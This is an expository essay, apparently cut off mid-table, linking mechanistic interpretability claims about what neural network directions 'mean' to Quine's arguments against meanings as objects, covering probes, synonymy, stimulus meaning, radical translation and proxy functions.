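# Representational content in neural networks and the question of inner meanings

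## What is claimed when a network state is said to mean something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Engineers design the layers, but they don't write the rules the network follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, example by example, until the outputs are right often enough. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the output is a probability for every word or piece of a word (a *token*) that might come next. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can look up every number in it, but this doesn't show what the numbers do. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work that out.

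Researchers often describe neural networks in terms of meaning. They report that a unit in a vision network detects curves, that a language model represents whether a noun is singular or plural, or that a model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Concepts and meanings would be strange things to find in a machine, though these reports sound like ordinary findings about what it contains. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) held that nobody needs to believe in concepts or meanings anywhere, even in human heads. If he was right, either the researchers' reports are false or they can be true of a network that contains no meanings. Deciding between those options requires looking carefully at what the reports claim and at a little of the mathematics behind them.

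### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. Activations in real models have thousands of entries, but this example uses one with three, h = (3, 1, 2).

Three numbers, such as h = (3, 1, 2), specify a point in three-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line through that space, which one can write as another list of three numbers scaled to length 1, such as w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product, w·h, measures how far h lies along w. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, which here is 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2.6.

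A *linear probe* turns that measurement into a yes or a no with the help of one more number, b:

score = w·h + b

With b = −2 the score is 0.6, and any score above zero counts as yes. What a yes means depends on how the probe was trained. A researcher might collect a few thousand texts, half of which mention the Golden Gate Bridge, run them through the network, and search by computer for the w and b that best separate the activations of the bridge texts from the others. If the probe then sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text mentions the bridge. A text about cooking might produce h = (1, 0, 5), which scores −1.4 and counts as no. The 5 does not affect the score because the third entry of w is zero.

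Because the probe only takes a weighted sum, its success shows that the information is in a form that later layers could easily use. Information can be present without being in such a form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives the example of the retina. The retina's signals contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear readout can recover it only after a good deal of further processing.

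To test whether the later layers use this information, a researcher makes an *intervention*. She changes the activation partway through the computation and lets the later layers carry on from the altered list. Adding five units of w to the original h gives (6, 5, 2), and the probe's score rises from 0.6 to 5.6. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it, h − (w·h)w, which leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), a list whose dot product with w is zero. She then looks at what the model writes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the procedure for grammatical number. Suppose a probe can read off whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If erasing only that information makes the model continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "is", that is evidence that the later layers depended on it.

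### Vehicle and content

The description so far covers only numbers and the effects of changing them. Labels such as the *bridge* direction or the *plural* direction add a claim about meaning. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, which is the item in the network that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what it represents. The vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content might be a bridge, a colour, or the claim that Paris is in France. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are content.

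Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for components of a model and for properties of its input, such as positive sentiment, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A philosopher's blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use the word for parts of the network, writing that features "are connected by weights". But they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. In Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), features are usually things a neuron might fire for, like the colour red or a dog's snout, and occasionally directions in the network's activation space.

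Even when "feature" refers to something inside the network, it has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four internal things called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions), and the nodes of a circuit (the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour). In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers have to posit and then discover. They mean variables in the network's computation, so this is a claim about vehicles. Later in the paper, however, they describe representations as being *of* features, and there a feature is something in the data.

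Using "feature" for both a vehicle and its content can also suggest a third thing. Consider the claim "the network contains a Golden Gate Bridge feature". If "feature" means the vehicle, the claim is that the network contains a direction. If it means the content, the claim is that the network contains a large steel bridge, which is false. A reader who combines the two senses ends up picturing an inner bridge-meaning, something located in the network like the direction but with the bridge's identity. Such a thing may exist, but an ambiguous word is no evidence for it. Quine (1948) observed in *On What There Is* that nobody confuses the Parthenon with the Parthenon-idea, because only the Parthenon is visible, and that the confusion starts with Pegasus, where there is no visible object to contrast with the idea. "Positive sentiment" is likely to cause more confusion than the bridge for much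 the same reason, since it isn't a visible object either.

### Three claims in one sentence

Once vehicle and content are apart, so are several things that a person might be asserting with the words "this model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge":

- The causal claim: there is a direction in the model's activation space, and changing activations along it changes the output.
- The aboutness claim: that direction is about the Golden Gate Bridge.
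- The object claim: there is a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, an object in its own right, distinct from the direction and from the bridge, and the direction carries it.

Interventions test the causal claim directly, and in this case they support it well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers found a direction in one of Anthropic's Claude models and showed that strengthening it enough made the model say it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

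The aboutness claim is stronger, because whatever is about something can also be wrong about it. Suppose the probe from the worked example gives a score of 0.6 to a text about the Brooklyn Bridge. The network has made a mistake if the direction is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but is correct if the direction is about big suspension bridges. The score and the effect of any intervention are the same in both cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe the sceptic's more general worry that any network good at predicting text will contain quantities that vary with the things the text describes, so finding one that varies with the bridge does not yet show that it is *about* the bridge.

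A direction can strongly affect what a model does and still, as far as anyone can tell, be about nothing. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, up to four numbers in a layer's output are far larger than the rest, the largest being about 10,000 times the median. (They call each number an activation; here the word means the whole list.) The four appear at two fixed positions in the list, each of which is an axis of activation space and therefore a direction. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at one layer, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm, so the evidence that these directions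 affect the model's behavior is very strong.

Sun and colleagues then set the four numbers to their averages over a hundred texts instead of zero, and almost nothing changed, with perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The numbers stay nearly the same whatever the text is about, so the later layers cannot get information about its subject from them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the numbers work as a constant offset, much like b in the probe. Even the loosest notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, on which a person's heart rate represents her excitement, requires a state to vary with what it represents. The numbers may still mean "this is the first token", since the start of the text is one of the few places where they occur, but the damage done by zeroing them does not show this, and it would need a separate argument.

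The aboutness claim can be true while the object claim is false, at least on one way of understanding content. For Williams and colleagues, the content of a vehicle is the external condition it represents, so the content of the bridge direction is the bridge itself, the physical structure in San Francisco. This account involves a direction, a bridge and a relation between them, but no concept. The relation has to do with what causes the direction, how the network uses it or how training produced it.

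This reading is harder to accept when the examples are less concrete. Williams and colleagues count propositions among the possible contents, and a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is the sort of object in dispute. A *unicorn* direction has nothing in the world to represent. Quine also repeats an argument from the logician Gottlob Frege that a meaning is not the thing represented, even where that thing exists. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" name the same planet, but it took an astronomer's observations to establish that. Somebody who merely understood the two phrases would not have known it, so their meanings must differ, and neither meaning can be the planet. Quine accepted the argument but still declined to count meanings among the things that exist. A more ordinary noun helps show how someone could hold both positions.

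### Commitment and paraphrase

Suppose a woman moves to another city for her brother's sake. "Her brother's sake" has the same grammatical form as "her brother's house", but hardly anyone would conclude that there is a sake, as they would conclude that there is a house if she moved into her brother's house. Asked to explain, a speaker would say that she moved to help her brother, which conveys everything the first sentence did but mentions only two people and a move.

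The issue here is *ontological commitment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* defines a theory's commitments as the things that must exist if the theory is to be true. Quine identifies them by looking at what words like "some" and "there is" range over. "Some dogs are white", ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x)), requires white dogs to exist, but not a further object, whiteness, that they have in common. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, which are abstract, because "some" ranges over species in that sentence. The speaker remains committed to species until somebody produces a *paraphrase*, another sentence that serves the same purpose and can be true even if species don't exist. Philosophers disagree about what makes a paraphrase good enough.

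In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine remarks that inferring a meaning from the fact that a sentence "has meaning" is no better than inferring sakes from "for the sake of". Haze (2025), who quotes the passage in *Sakes Exist*, argues that sakes do exist, that philosophers dismiss them without giving reasons, and that the supposedly nonsensical questions about such things have sensible answers. Even readers who don't go that far should grant that a paraphrase shows only that speakers can get by without sakes, not that there are none.

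Is the model's concept of the bridge an object, like a house, or can the noun be paraphrased away, like "sake"? A first paraphrase might be "some direction in the model's activation space responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and steers what the model writes about it." That requires a direction and a bridge but no concept. (Directions and numbers are abstract objects too, and Quine admitted that classical mathematics is committed to many such objects, but the dispute here is about meanings.) Other sentences are harder to paraphrase. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that networks often rely on "concepts that are not obvious to humans", which, taken at face value, means that there are some concepts that networks use and people miss. "Models A and B share a concept" has the same form, ∃x (Concept(x) ∧ Has(A, x) ∧ Has(B, x)), and its "some" ranges over concepts just as the biologist's ranged over species.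 Anyone who rejects the object claim must also paraphrase these sentences or give a reason for abandoning them.

On the neighbouring question of whether language models have beliefs, Millière and Buckner find positions all the way from eliminativism to realism. For the sentence about the bridge, four answers need examining:

- Realism about inner meanings: the direction carries a concept, and the concept is an object as real as the direction.
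- Realism about content without inner meanings: the direction really is about the bridge, because of its causes, its use or its history, and no further object comes into it.
- Interpretationism: the direction is about the bridge if the best overall interpretation of the system assigns it that content.
- Eliminativism: directions and their effects are real enough, but serious description should drop the talk of what they are about.

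## Quine's case against meanings as objects

The object claim, that a direction in a network carries a concept, fits an old picture of how words work. In "Ontological Relativity", a pair of lectures from 1968, Quine called this picture the myth of a museum, in which meanings are the exhibits and words are the labels. English speakers label a certain exhibit "rabbit" and French speakers label the same one "lapin", so translating between the languages means changing labels. Two words are synonyms if they label the same exhibit.

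Quine's main complaint about treating meanings as objects was that he thought it leads people to assume that every word has one definite meaning, regardless of anything its speakers do or would do. This concerned him more than the idea that such meanings would have to be ghostly things in the mind. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he took meaning to be primarily a property of behaviour. Quine (1960) gives his reason at the start of *Word and Object*. People learn a language from other people, relying only on what anyone present could observe about what to say and when.

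His argument against the exhibits runs through several works, and it has four premises:

1. Talk of meanings comes down to saying that an expression is significant or that two expressions are synonymous, and neither remark requires an object called a meaning.
2. Nobody should accept a kind of object without a standard for telling when there is one such object and when there are two.
3. For meanings, that standard could only be synonymy.
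4. Nobody has explained synonymy except in terms that presuppose it, and the best behavioural replacement falls short of it.

If the premises hold, nobody has a good reason to believe that meanings exist. This does not prove that there are none, just as paraphrasing "sake" did not prove that there are no sakes.

### Significance and synonymy without meanings

In *On What There Is*, Quine argues with an invented philosopher called McX, who believes in more things than Quine does. McX says Quine admits that the words "is red" have a meaning, so there is at least one meaning, which McX suspects is much the same thing as the attribute of redness. Quine agrees that the words are meaningful but refuses to accept that meanings exist. They could agree about whether every string of words is meaningful, but only McX would add that each meaningful string stands in some relation to an abstract object.

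Logical notation makes the difference visible. Here are two readings of "e has a meaning", followed by two readings of "e and f have the same meaning":

- McX: ∃m Means(e, m). Quine: Significant(e).
- McX: ∃m (Means(e, m) ∧ Means(f, m)). Quine: Synonymous(e, f).

McX's readings quantify over meanings, whereas Quine's require only that expressions exist. A dictionary defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man", which is another expression and not the meaning itself. For Quine, giving the meaning of a word is just uttering a synonym that the listener will find clearer.

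Quine accepts that scientists can posit things nobody can see when these explain what people can see. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) treats even ordinary physical objects as posits, justified because they simplify our account of experience, and puts atoms and the classes of mathematics on the same footing. But he doesn't think positing meanings is justified in this way. Suppose someone says that English speakers interchange "bachelor" and "unmarried man" because both express one meaning. This only repeats the fact it is meant to explain, unless there is a way to find out which meaning an expression has other than by checking what speakers would interchange it with.

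### When there is one meaning and when there are two

A second invented philosopher, Wyman, believes in merely possible things. Quine asks him whether the possible fat man in a certain doorway and the possible bald man in the same doorway are one possible man or two. Nothing seems to settle the question, and Quine sees no sense in talking of entities that one can't meaningfully call the same or different. He later summarized this demand as "no entity without identity".

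The demand for identity criteria must allow some vagueness. Clouds exist even though nobody can say exactly how many are over a city on a breezy afternoon. But people know roughly what it means to ask whether a cloud is the one they saw a minute ago. Quine says that with meanings it isn't even clear "when we have two and when we have one".

Sets are identical if they have the same members, and Quine wanted a standard of this kind for meanings. The obvious candidate is that expressions e and f have the same meaning if and only if they are synonymous. If there were a clear standard of synonymy, the meaning of an expression could be defined as the set of all its synonyms, [e] = {x : x is synonymous with e}. Quine accepted sets, so he could hardly deny that these existed, but he expected that anyone who found a standard of synonymy would have done so without appealing to meanings.

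The construction works only if synonymy is an equivalence relation. Every expression must be synonymous with itself, synonymy must run in both directions, and a synonym of a synonym of e must be a synonym of e. Without that last condition, transitivity, an expression can belong to several sets at once.

### The circle in *Two Dogmas*

Quine approaches synonymy by way of *analytic* statements, which are true by virtue of what their words mean, whatever the facts may be. Quine has two examples:

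(1) No unmarried man is married.

(2) No bachelor is married.

Statement (1) is a truth of logic. It stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", as long as "no" and "un-" are interpreted as usual. Statement (2) becomes false if "bachelor" means "plumber", but replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns it into (1). Statement (2) is analytic because the two expressions are synonyms, so an account of analyticity needs an account of synonymy.

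Quine argues that definitions don't usually explain why two expressions are synonyms. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" does so because she believes that people already use the two expressions alike, so she is reporting a synonymy rather than creating it. He allows one exception, where somebody introduces a new symbol expressly as an abbreviation for something longer.

Another idea is that two expressions are synonyms if they can replace each other in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. Quine sets aside trivial exceptions, such as the sentence that "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters. Suppose, as he does, that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals. Then "some creatures with a heart can swim" and "some creatures with a kidney can swim" must be both true or both false. In an *extensional* language,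 swapping terms that are true of the same things never affects the truth of a sentence, so these two expressions pass the test even though nobody would call them synonyms.

The test does better in a language that contains the word "necessarily". "Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true. Put "creatures with a kidney" at the end and the result is false, because there could have been an animal with one organ and not the other. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" survive the same swap. For the test to pick out synonyms, however, "necessarily" has to be true of analytic statements and no others, and anyone who understands it in that way already understands "analytic". The explanation has come back to where it started:

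analytic → synonymous → interchangeable even after "necessarily" → analytic

Quine concedes that this is not flatly circular and compares it to "a closed curve in space". He doesn't think artificial languages solve the problem either. The logician Rudolf Carnap gave such languages explicit "semantical rules". If a rule lists the analytic sentences of a language, we learn which sentences are called analytic but not what "analytic" means. If it lists only certain truths, then as far as Quine can see, only the heading on the page distinguishes a list of semantical rules from any other list of truths.

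The verification theory offers a more promising way to define synonymy without circularity. It holds that the meaning of a statement is the method of confirming or disconfirming it, so two statements are synonymous if the same experiences would count for and against both. Quine replies that we can't test statements against experience one at a time. If a thermometer reads 104°C in boiling water at sea level, a chemist can give up her belief about the boiling point, but she can also decide that the water was impure or the thermometer faulty. The reading doesn't count for or against any one of these statements in isolation, so no statement has its own set of confirming experiences to compare with another's.

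### Stimulus meaning

Notions that explain one another are harmless if there is a way in from outside. In *Word and Object*, Quine looks for one in behaviour. A linguist puts a short sentence to a speaker as a question while she is seeing, hearing and feeling something, and notes whether she assents, dissents or does neither. A *stimulation* is the whole pattern of light, sound and so on that reaches her senses, over a period up to some fixed limit of, say, a few seconds. For one speaker at one time:

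A(S) = the stimulations that would prompt her to assent to S

D(S) = the stimulations that would prompt her to dissent from S

stimulus meaning of S = ⟨A(S), D(S)⟩

Two sentences are *stimulus-synonymous* for a speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning. Stimulus meaning includes both the stimulations that prompt her assent and those that prompt her dissent, because many, such as a poor glimpse, prompt neither. A stimulation belongs to A(S), the set that prompts assent to S, only if some other stimulation would have led her to dissent, so a yes she would have given anyway doesn't count. The definition doesn't refer to what she has in mind, and it works for words for things that don't exist. "Unicorn" and "goblin" are both true of nothing, but some patterns of light would prompt assent to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?".

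The definition works best for what Quine calls *observation sentences*, to which different speakers respond alike. "Red" is one of the best cases and "Rabbit" is a little worse. Quine imagines a linguist among people who say "Gavagai" when there are rabbits about. A local fly, unknown to the linguist, tends to hover near rabbits. If the local people saw a blurred movement in the grass with such a fly above it, they would assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist would not assent to "Rabbit?" on seeing the same thing. Quine doubts that any experiment could support the natural explanation, that the local people know something about flies which is no part of what their word means. One could equally say that the word changed its meaning slightly when people learned about the fly. Quine concludes that speakers' knowledge of the world can't be separated out from their dispositions to respond.

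The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because their stimulus meanings nearly coincide. Near-coincidence is good enough for translation, but it is not transitive. Suppose that three languages each have a sentence to which ten kinds of glimpse prompt assent, and that two sentences count as alike if they share at least nine of these kinds. The kinds are numbered 1 to 10 for the first sentence, 2 to 11 for the second and 3 to 12 for the third. The first and second sentences are alike, and so are the second and third, but the first and third share only eight kinds. The three sentences therefore cannot be sorted into meanings so that two sentences have the same meaning exactly when they are alike.

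"Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are Quine's clearest case of two expressions being alike in meaning with no plausible meaning for them to share. A speaker says yes to "Bachelor?" when she sees the face of a man she knows to be unmarried, and a speaker with different friends says yes to different faces. The word's stimulus meanings for the two speakers barely overlap, although both understand it perfectly well, so its stimulus meaning is not what anyone would call its meaning. But for any one speaker, the faces that get a yes to "Bachelor?" also get a yes to "Unmarried man?", and vice versa, so the two expressions are stimulus-synonymous for her. Quine writes that "we may welcome the synonymy and let the meaning go".

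Even stimulus synonymy isn't quite ordinary synonymy. Quine's example is an American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are stimulus-synonymous for an expert, because no stimulation would make him apply one term and not the other. If he saw the Indian's head on a coin with a different back, he would call the coin a fake. Yet people learn that the two terms apply to the same coins only by turning coins over, and a novice who saw the fake would conclude that there were two kinds of Indian nickel. Quine therefore asks for expressions that are stimulus-synonymous for almost everybody, which excludes the two nickel terms but keeps "bachelor" and "unmarried man".

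That repair does not help with sentences that nobody will give up. Almost everyone would assent to "2 + 2 = 4" and "There have been black dogs" after any few seconds of stimulation. In the exact sense, nothing prompts assent to or dissent from either sentence, so both halves of both stimulus meanings are empty and the two sentences are stimulus-synonymous. Quine himself uses the black dogs example to show that his behavioural notion of analyticity counts too many sentences as analytic, and he calls his substitutes for the intuitive notions "a behavioristic ersatz".

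Theoretical sentences have the same problem, because experience bears on them mostly through other sentences. Longer stimulations would help in principle, but a speaker who had a month of strange experiences might revise her theories in ways nobody could predict. In theoretical science, even the intuition of synonymy weakens. Physicists introduced "momentum" as short for "mass times velocity", p = mv. Quine remarks that if they later dropped the proportionality, people would probably see a change of theory and not specifically a change of meaning. Einstein's relativity does drop it, giving p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²).

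### Propositions and belief

Philosophers who believe in propositions usually take them to be the meanings of whole sentences. On this view, "Paris is in France" and "Paris liegt in Frankreich" express the same proposition because they are synonymous. Quine rejects propositions for the same reason he rejects other meanings. He argues that we can't say whether two sentences express the same proposition without relying on synonymy, which nobody has explained.

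Reports of belief look like a strong reason to accept them anyway. "Marie believes that Paris is in France" seems to relate Marie to something, and that something can't be a fact, since people also believe falsehoods. It has to be finely divided too, because a person can believe that the Evening Star is a planet without believing it of the Morning Star. In the sixth chapter of *Word and Object*, "Flight from Intension" (an intension is a meaning, as opposed to the things a word is true of), Quine considers putting a sentence where the proposition was:

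Marie believes-true "Paris is in France".

The sentence belongs to the language of the person making the report, and Marie doesn't need to know that language. In his 1956 paper "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes", Quine had applied the idea even to a mouse that fears a cat. He thought this was no worse than describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise.

Sentences are easier to tell apart than propositions because they can be identified by their spelling and language, and they distinguish the Evening Star belief from the Morning Star belief. "Marie and Karl believe the same thing" becomes ∃s (Believes-true(Marie, s) ∧ Believes-true(Karl, s)), where s ranges over sentences. But this doesn't explain how Marie can be related to an English sentence she has never heard. If she speaks only French, the reporter has to translate by judging which English sentence suits her, and Quine held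 that translation often has no uniquely right answer. He was therefore content to leave such reports to everyday use. He also considered dropping the sentence and treating "believes that Paris is in France" as one long predicate that is true or false of Marie. This removes the object of belief, but it leaves no straightforward way to say that there is something she and Karl both believe.

### Grice and Strawson's defence of synonymy

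*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) replies that a distinction can be real even if nobody has defined it to Quine's satisfaction. People who use the word "analytic" largely agree about which statements it fits, including new ones, so they must be marking some difference. The circle of definitions doesn't show that the notions in it are empty either. "Morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules" also explain one another, and few people would call them senseless for that reason.

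Grice and Strawson also offer an informal way into the circle. Someone claims that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult theory in logic. The listener doesn't believe it, but she would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions on it. Someone else claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is no freak. The listener doesn't know what to disbelieve. Whatever creature he showed her, she would at most conclude that she now understood what he had meant. Grice and Strawson base the notion of logical impossibility on this contrast between not believing and not understanding.

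Quine can accept the contrast. In *Word and Object* he says that hearing someone deny an analytic sentence is rather like hearing a sentence in a foreign language. People learn "bachelor" through its connection with other words, so if a speaker cuts its tie to "unmarried man", his listeners have almost no other way to tell how he is using it. Sample coins keep the use of "Indian nickel" steady, and "momentum" has so many ties to other terms that no single one is crucial. On this account the agreement that impressed Grice and Strawson is genuine, but it comes from how people learn words and does not require meanings as objects. Grice and Strawson had foreseen a similar reply, that users of "analytic" mark some difference but misunderstand its nature, and had said that it would take much more argument than the circularity objection provided. Quine's remarks on learning supply part of that argument,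 though he admits that they are conjecture.

Grice and Strawson also use Quine's exception for abbreviations against him. If he understands the synonymy that someone creates by stipulation, they argue, he should understand the same relation between words that nobody stipulated to be synonymous. They compare him to a man who understands how one thing can fit into another only if somebody made it to fit. The example of "momentum" suggests a reply. A stipulation establishes how to use a new word when people adopt it, but it doesn't make the synonymy permanent. As physics develops, the original definition becomes one accepted equation among many.

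Grice and Strawson's most direct challenge to Quine's 1948 paper concerns significance, which Quine wanted to keep. They argue that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous whenever every true answer for one is a true answer for the other. Anyone who rejects synonymy between sentences as senseless must therefore reject significance too. Quine could reply that a sentence can be significant even if the question of what it means has no fixed set of true answers. If giving the meaning is offering a clearer synonym, the right answer depends on who is asking, and a paraphrase that helps a child may be useless to a lawyer. But a paraphrase can still be wrong, and to explain the mistake Quine would need to fall back on stimulus synonymy, despite all its gaps.

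Grice and Strawson also repair the verification theory. They grant that experience confirms a statement only given assumptions about other statements, and count two statements as synonymous if, on any such assumptions, the same experiences confirm or disconfirm both to the same degree. Quine answers by restating this in terms of behaviour. He replaces "S₁ on the hypothesis H" with the conditional "if H then S₁", and argues that whenever S₁ and S₂ are stimulus-synonymous, "if H then S₁" and "if H then S₂" are too, so the repair draws no finer distinctions than stimulus synonymy did. If "if H then S" means only "not both H and not-S", he is right about "There have been black dogs" and "2 + 2 = 4", because people who never doubt either sentence will accept both conditionals whatever H is. But Grice and Strawson meant what follows on an assumption. On the assumption that every dog so far has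 been white, "There have been black dogs" is false and "2 + 2 = 4" is unaffected. Only their version separates the two sentences, so Quine's answer will persuade only someone who already accepts the behavioural replacement.

Even if Grice and Strawson are right, they have defended only a relation between expressions. They also allow that for some scientific statements it may be pointless to ask whether giving them up would change a concept or only an opinion. If an expression's meaning were the set of its synonyms, then "bachelor" and the kinship terms would have meanings, but "momentum" and many other terms in physics might have no definite meaning.

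## Translation manuals and the two kinds of indeterminacy

In the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine argues that for a great many sentences there is no fact about which translation is correct. This goes further than rejecting meanings as objects. Someone who rejects them can still believe that every foreign sentence has one correct translation, because "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" might be synonymous as a matter of fact without there being a third thing that both express. Quine imagines a linguist writing a *translation manual*, a systematic pairing of the sentences of one language with those of another, for people whom no outsider has met. She has no interpreter, related language or shared history to help her, and Quine calls her task *radical translation*. He admits that nobody does this in its pure form, since some chain of interpreters usually turns up, but it shows how much of a finished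 manual goes beyond the evidence.

### What the linguist can establish

A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Suppose that three of the villagers' sentences amount to "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A villager utters them one at a time, so she can't learn just by listening that he would accept the sentence for "Animal" whenever he volunteers the one for "Rabbit". To find that out, she has to ask him whether he accepts each sentence.

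To do that, she needs to know which of his words mean "yes" and "no". Gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. If the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok", she can repeat the villagers' own remarks back to them. The word she hears more often in reply is probably "yes". She can also answer their remarks with each word in turn and see which they take more calmly. If her later work goes badly, she may have to revise her guess.

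The translator also has to discount answers the villager would have given anyway, so she asks, shows him something, and asks again. If his answer changes, what she showed him probably changed it. These tests let her translate observation sentences. Her conclusions might be wrong, but only in the way any generalization from samples might be.

*Pursuit of truth* (Quine, 1992) revises this account. Quine had originally described the linguist as matching stimulus meanings, the stimulations that prompt a speaker to answer yes or no to a sentence. But a stimulation is the triggering of particular nerve endings, and two people share no nerve endings. In the later version, the linguist imagines herself in the villager's position and asks what she would have said there. A manual succeeds if it makes conversation and negotiation go smoothly, and Quine prefers to call manuals better or worse rather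 than right or wrong.

Logical connectives come next. The linguist can identify three of them from patterns of assent and dissent:

- "Not" turns a short sentence to which a speaker assents into one from which he dissents, and the reverse.
- "And" makes a compound to which he assents exactly when he would assent to both parts.
- "Or" makes a compound from which he dissents exactly when he would dissent from both parts.

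The test sentences have to be short because people lose track of long ones. The tests for "and" and "not" make it hard for the translator to discover a people who accept contradictions. If villagers assented to a sentence she translated as "p and not p", their words would fail her test for "and" or "not", and she would have a reason to translate them differently. Spanish speakers say "No hay nada", literally "There isn't nothing", and a sensible translator treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative. In general, the sillier the belief a manual attributes to someone, the more likely the manual is wrong.

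Even before she can translate them, the linguist can also pick out sentences that the villagers accept whatever happens, and pairs of sentences to which a given villager always gives the same answer. But she has no comparable test for identifying the villagers' expressions for "all", "some" or "is the same as", and this is where the difficulty of working out what "gavagai" refers to begins.

### Analytical hypotheses and gavagai

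The villagers' language has infinitely many sentences, and the linguist has independent evidence for translating only a few of them. To translate the rest, she cuts the sentences she has heard into recurring pieces, calls the pieces words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They form a dictionary and a grammar, which together produce a translation for every sentence, including sentences no villager has uttered.

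The hypotheses must reproduce the translations she has already established, and should turn sentences that the villagers never doubt into sentences that English speakers never doubt. But she may keep a translation such as "All rabbits are men reincarnate" for a sentence the whole village firmly accepts, if avoiding it would make the manual much more complicated. She is already weighing considerations against each other, and nobody has specified how much each should count.

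As a one-word sentence, "Gavagai" can be translated as "Rabbit" or "There's a rabbit". But "Gavagai" also occurs as a word in longer sentences, where it might be true of rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts, such as a foot still on its rabbit. It might even name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Wherever there is one of these, there are all the others, so the villager will assent to "Gavagai?" in the same circumstances whichever the word means. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

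The obvious next step is to ask a question about identity. The linguist points to a rabbit at noon and again at one o'clock and asks whether this is the same gavagai as before. The villager says yes, which seems to rule out stages, since the stage at noon is over by one. But she asked the question in his language, and she had to decide how to translate the phrase she used for "is the same as". Two manuals can handle his answer:

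| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| the phrase in the question | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| what the villager agreed to | It is the same rabbit | These are stages of the same animal |

Both translations of his answer are true. Quine thinks the same would happen with further questions, because a change in the translation of one expression can always make up for a change in another. In *Word and Object* he calls this the inscrutability of reference. He later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name, since "inscrutability" suggests a hidden fact. Nimtz (2005) stresses that the thesis is not about vague or ambiguous words and is supposed to hold even if the logical form of every sentence is fixed.

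### A proxy function on three objects

Nobody has written out a complete manual for rabbit stages, so the compensating changes it would need have not been fully demonstrated. Quine's second argument for the indeterminacy of reference, which anyone can check, uses a *proxy function*. This maps objects to objects, one to one, and reinterprets every name and predicate to match, without changing the wording of any sentence.

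A small example has a white cat called Tom, a brown dog called Rex and a white rabbit called Flo. Rex chases Tom, Tom chases Flo, and there is no other chasing. A language with three names and two predicates describes them. On the ordinary reading, the names refer to the animals one would expect, and the predicates are true of the following:

White: Tom, Flo

Chases: ⟨Rex, Tom⟩, ⟨Tom, Flo⟩

Now let f be the function that moves every object one place round a circle:

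f(Tom) = Rex, f(Rex) = Flo, f(Flo) = Tom

On the new reading, each name refers to the proxy of its old bearer, so "Tom" refers to the dog, "Rex" to the rabbit and "Flo" to the cat. Each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it was true of before:

White: Rex, Tom

Chases: ⟨Flo, Rex⟩, ⟨Rex, Tom⟩

The language has twelve sentences that consist of a predicate and names. The table's middle column gives the object or pair that each sentence is about on the new reading.

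| Sentence | New reading applies the predicate to | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White(Tom) | Rex | true | true |
| White(Rex) | Flo | false | false |
| White(Flo) | Tom | true | true |
| Chases(Tom, Tom) | ⟨Rex, Rex⟩ | false | false |
| Chases(Tom, Rex) | ⟨Rex, Flo⟩ | false | false |
| Chases(Tom, Flo) | ⟨Rex, Tom⟩ | true | true |
| Chases(Rex, Tom) | ⟨Flo, Rex⟩ | true | true |
| Chases(Rex, Rex) | ⟨Flo, Flo⟩ | false | false |
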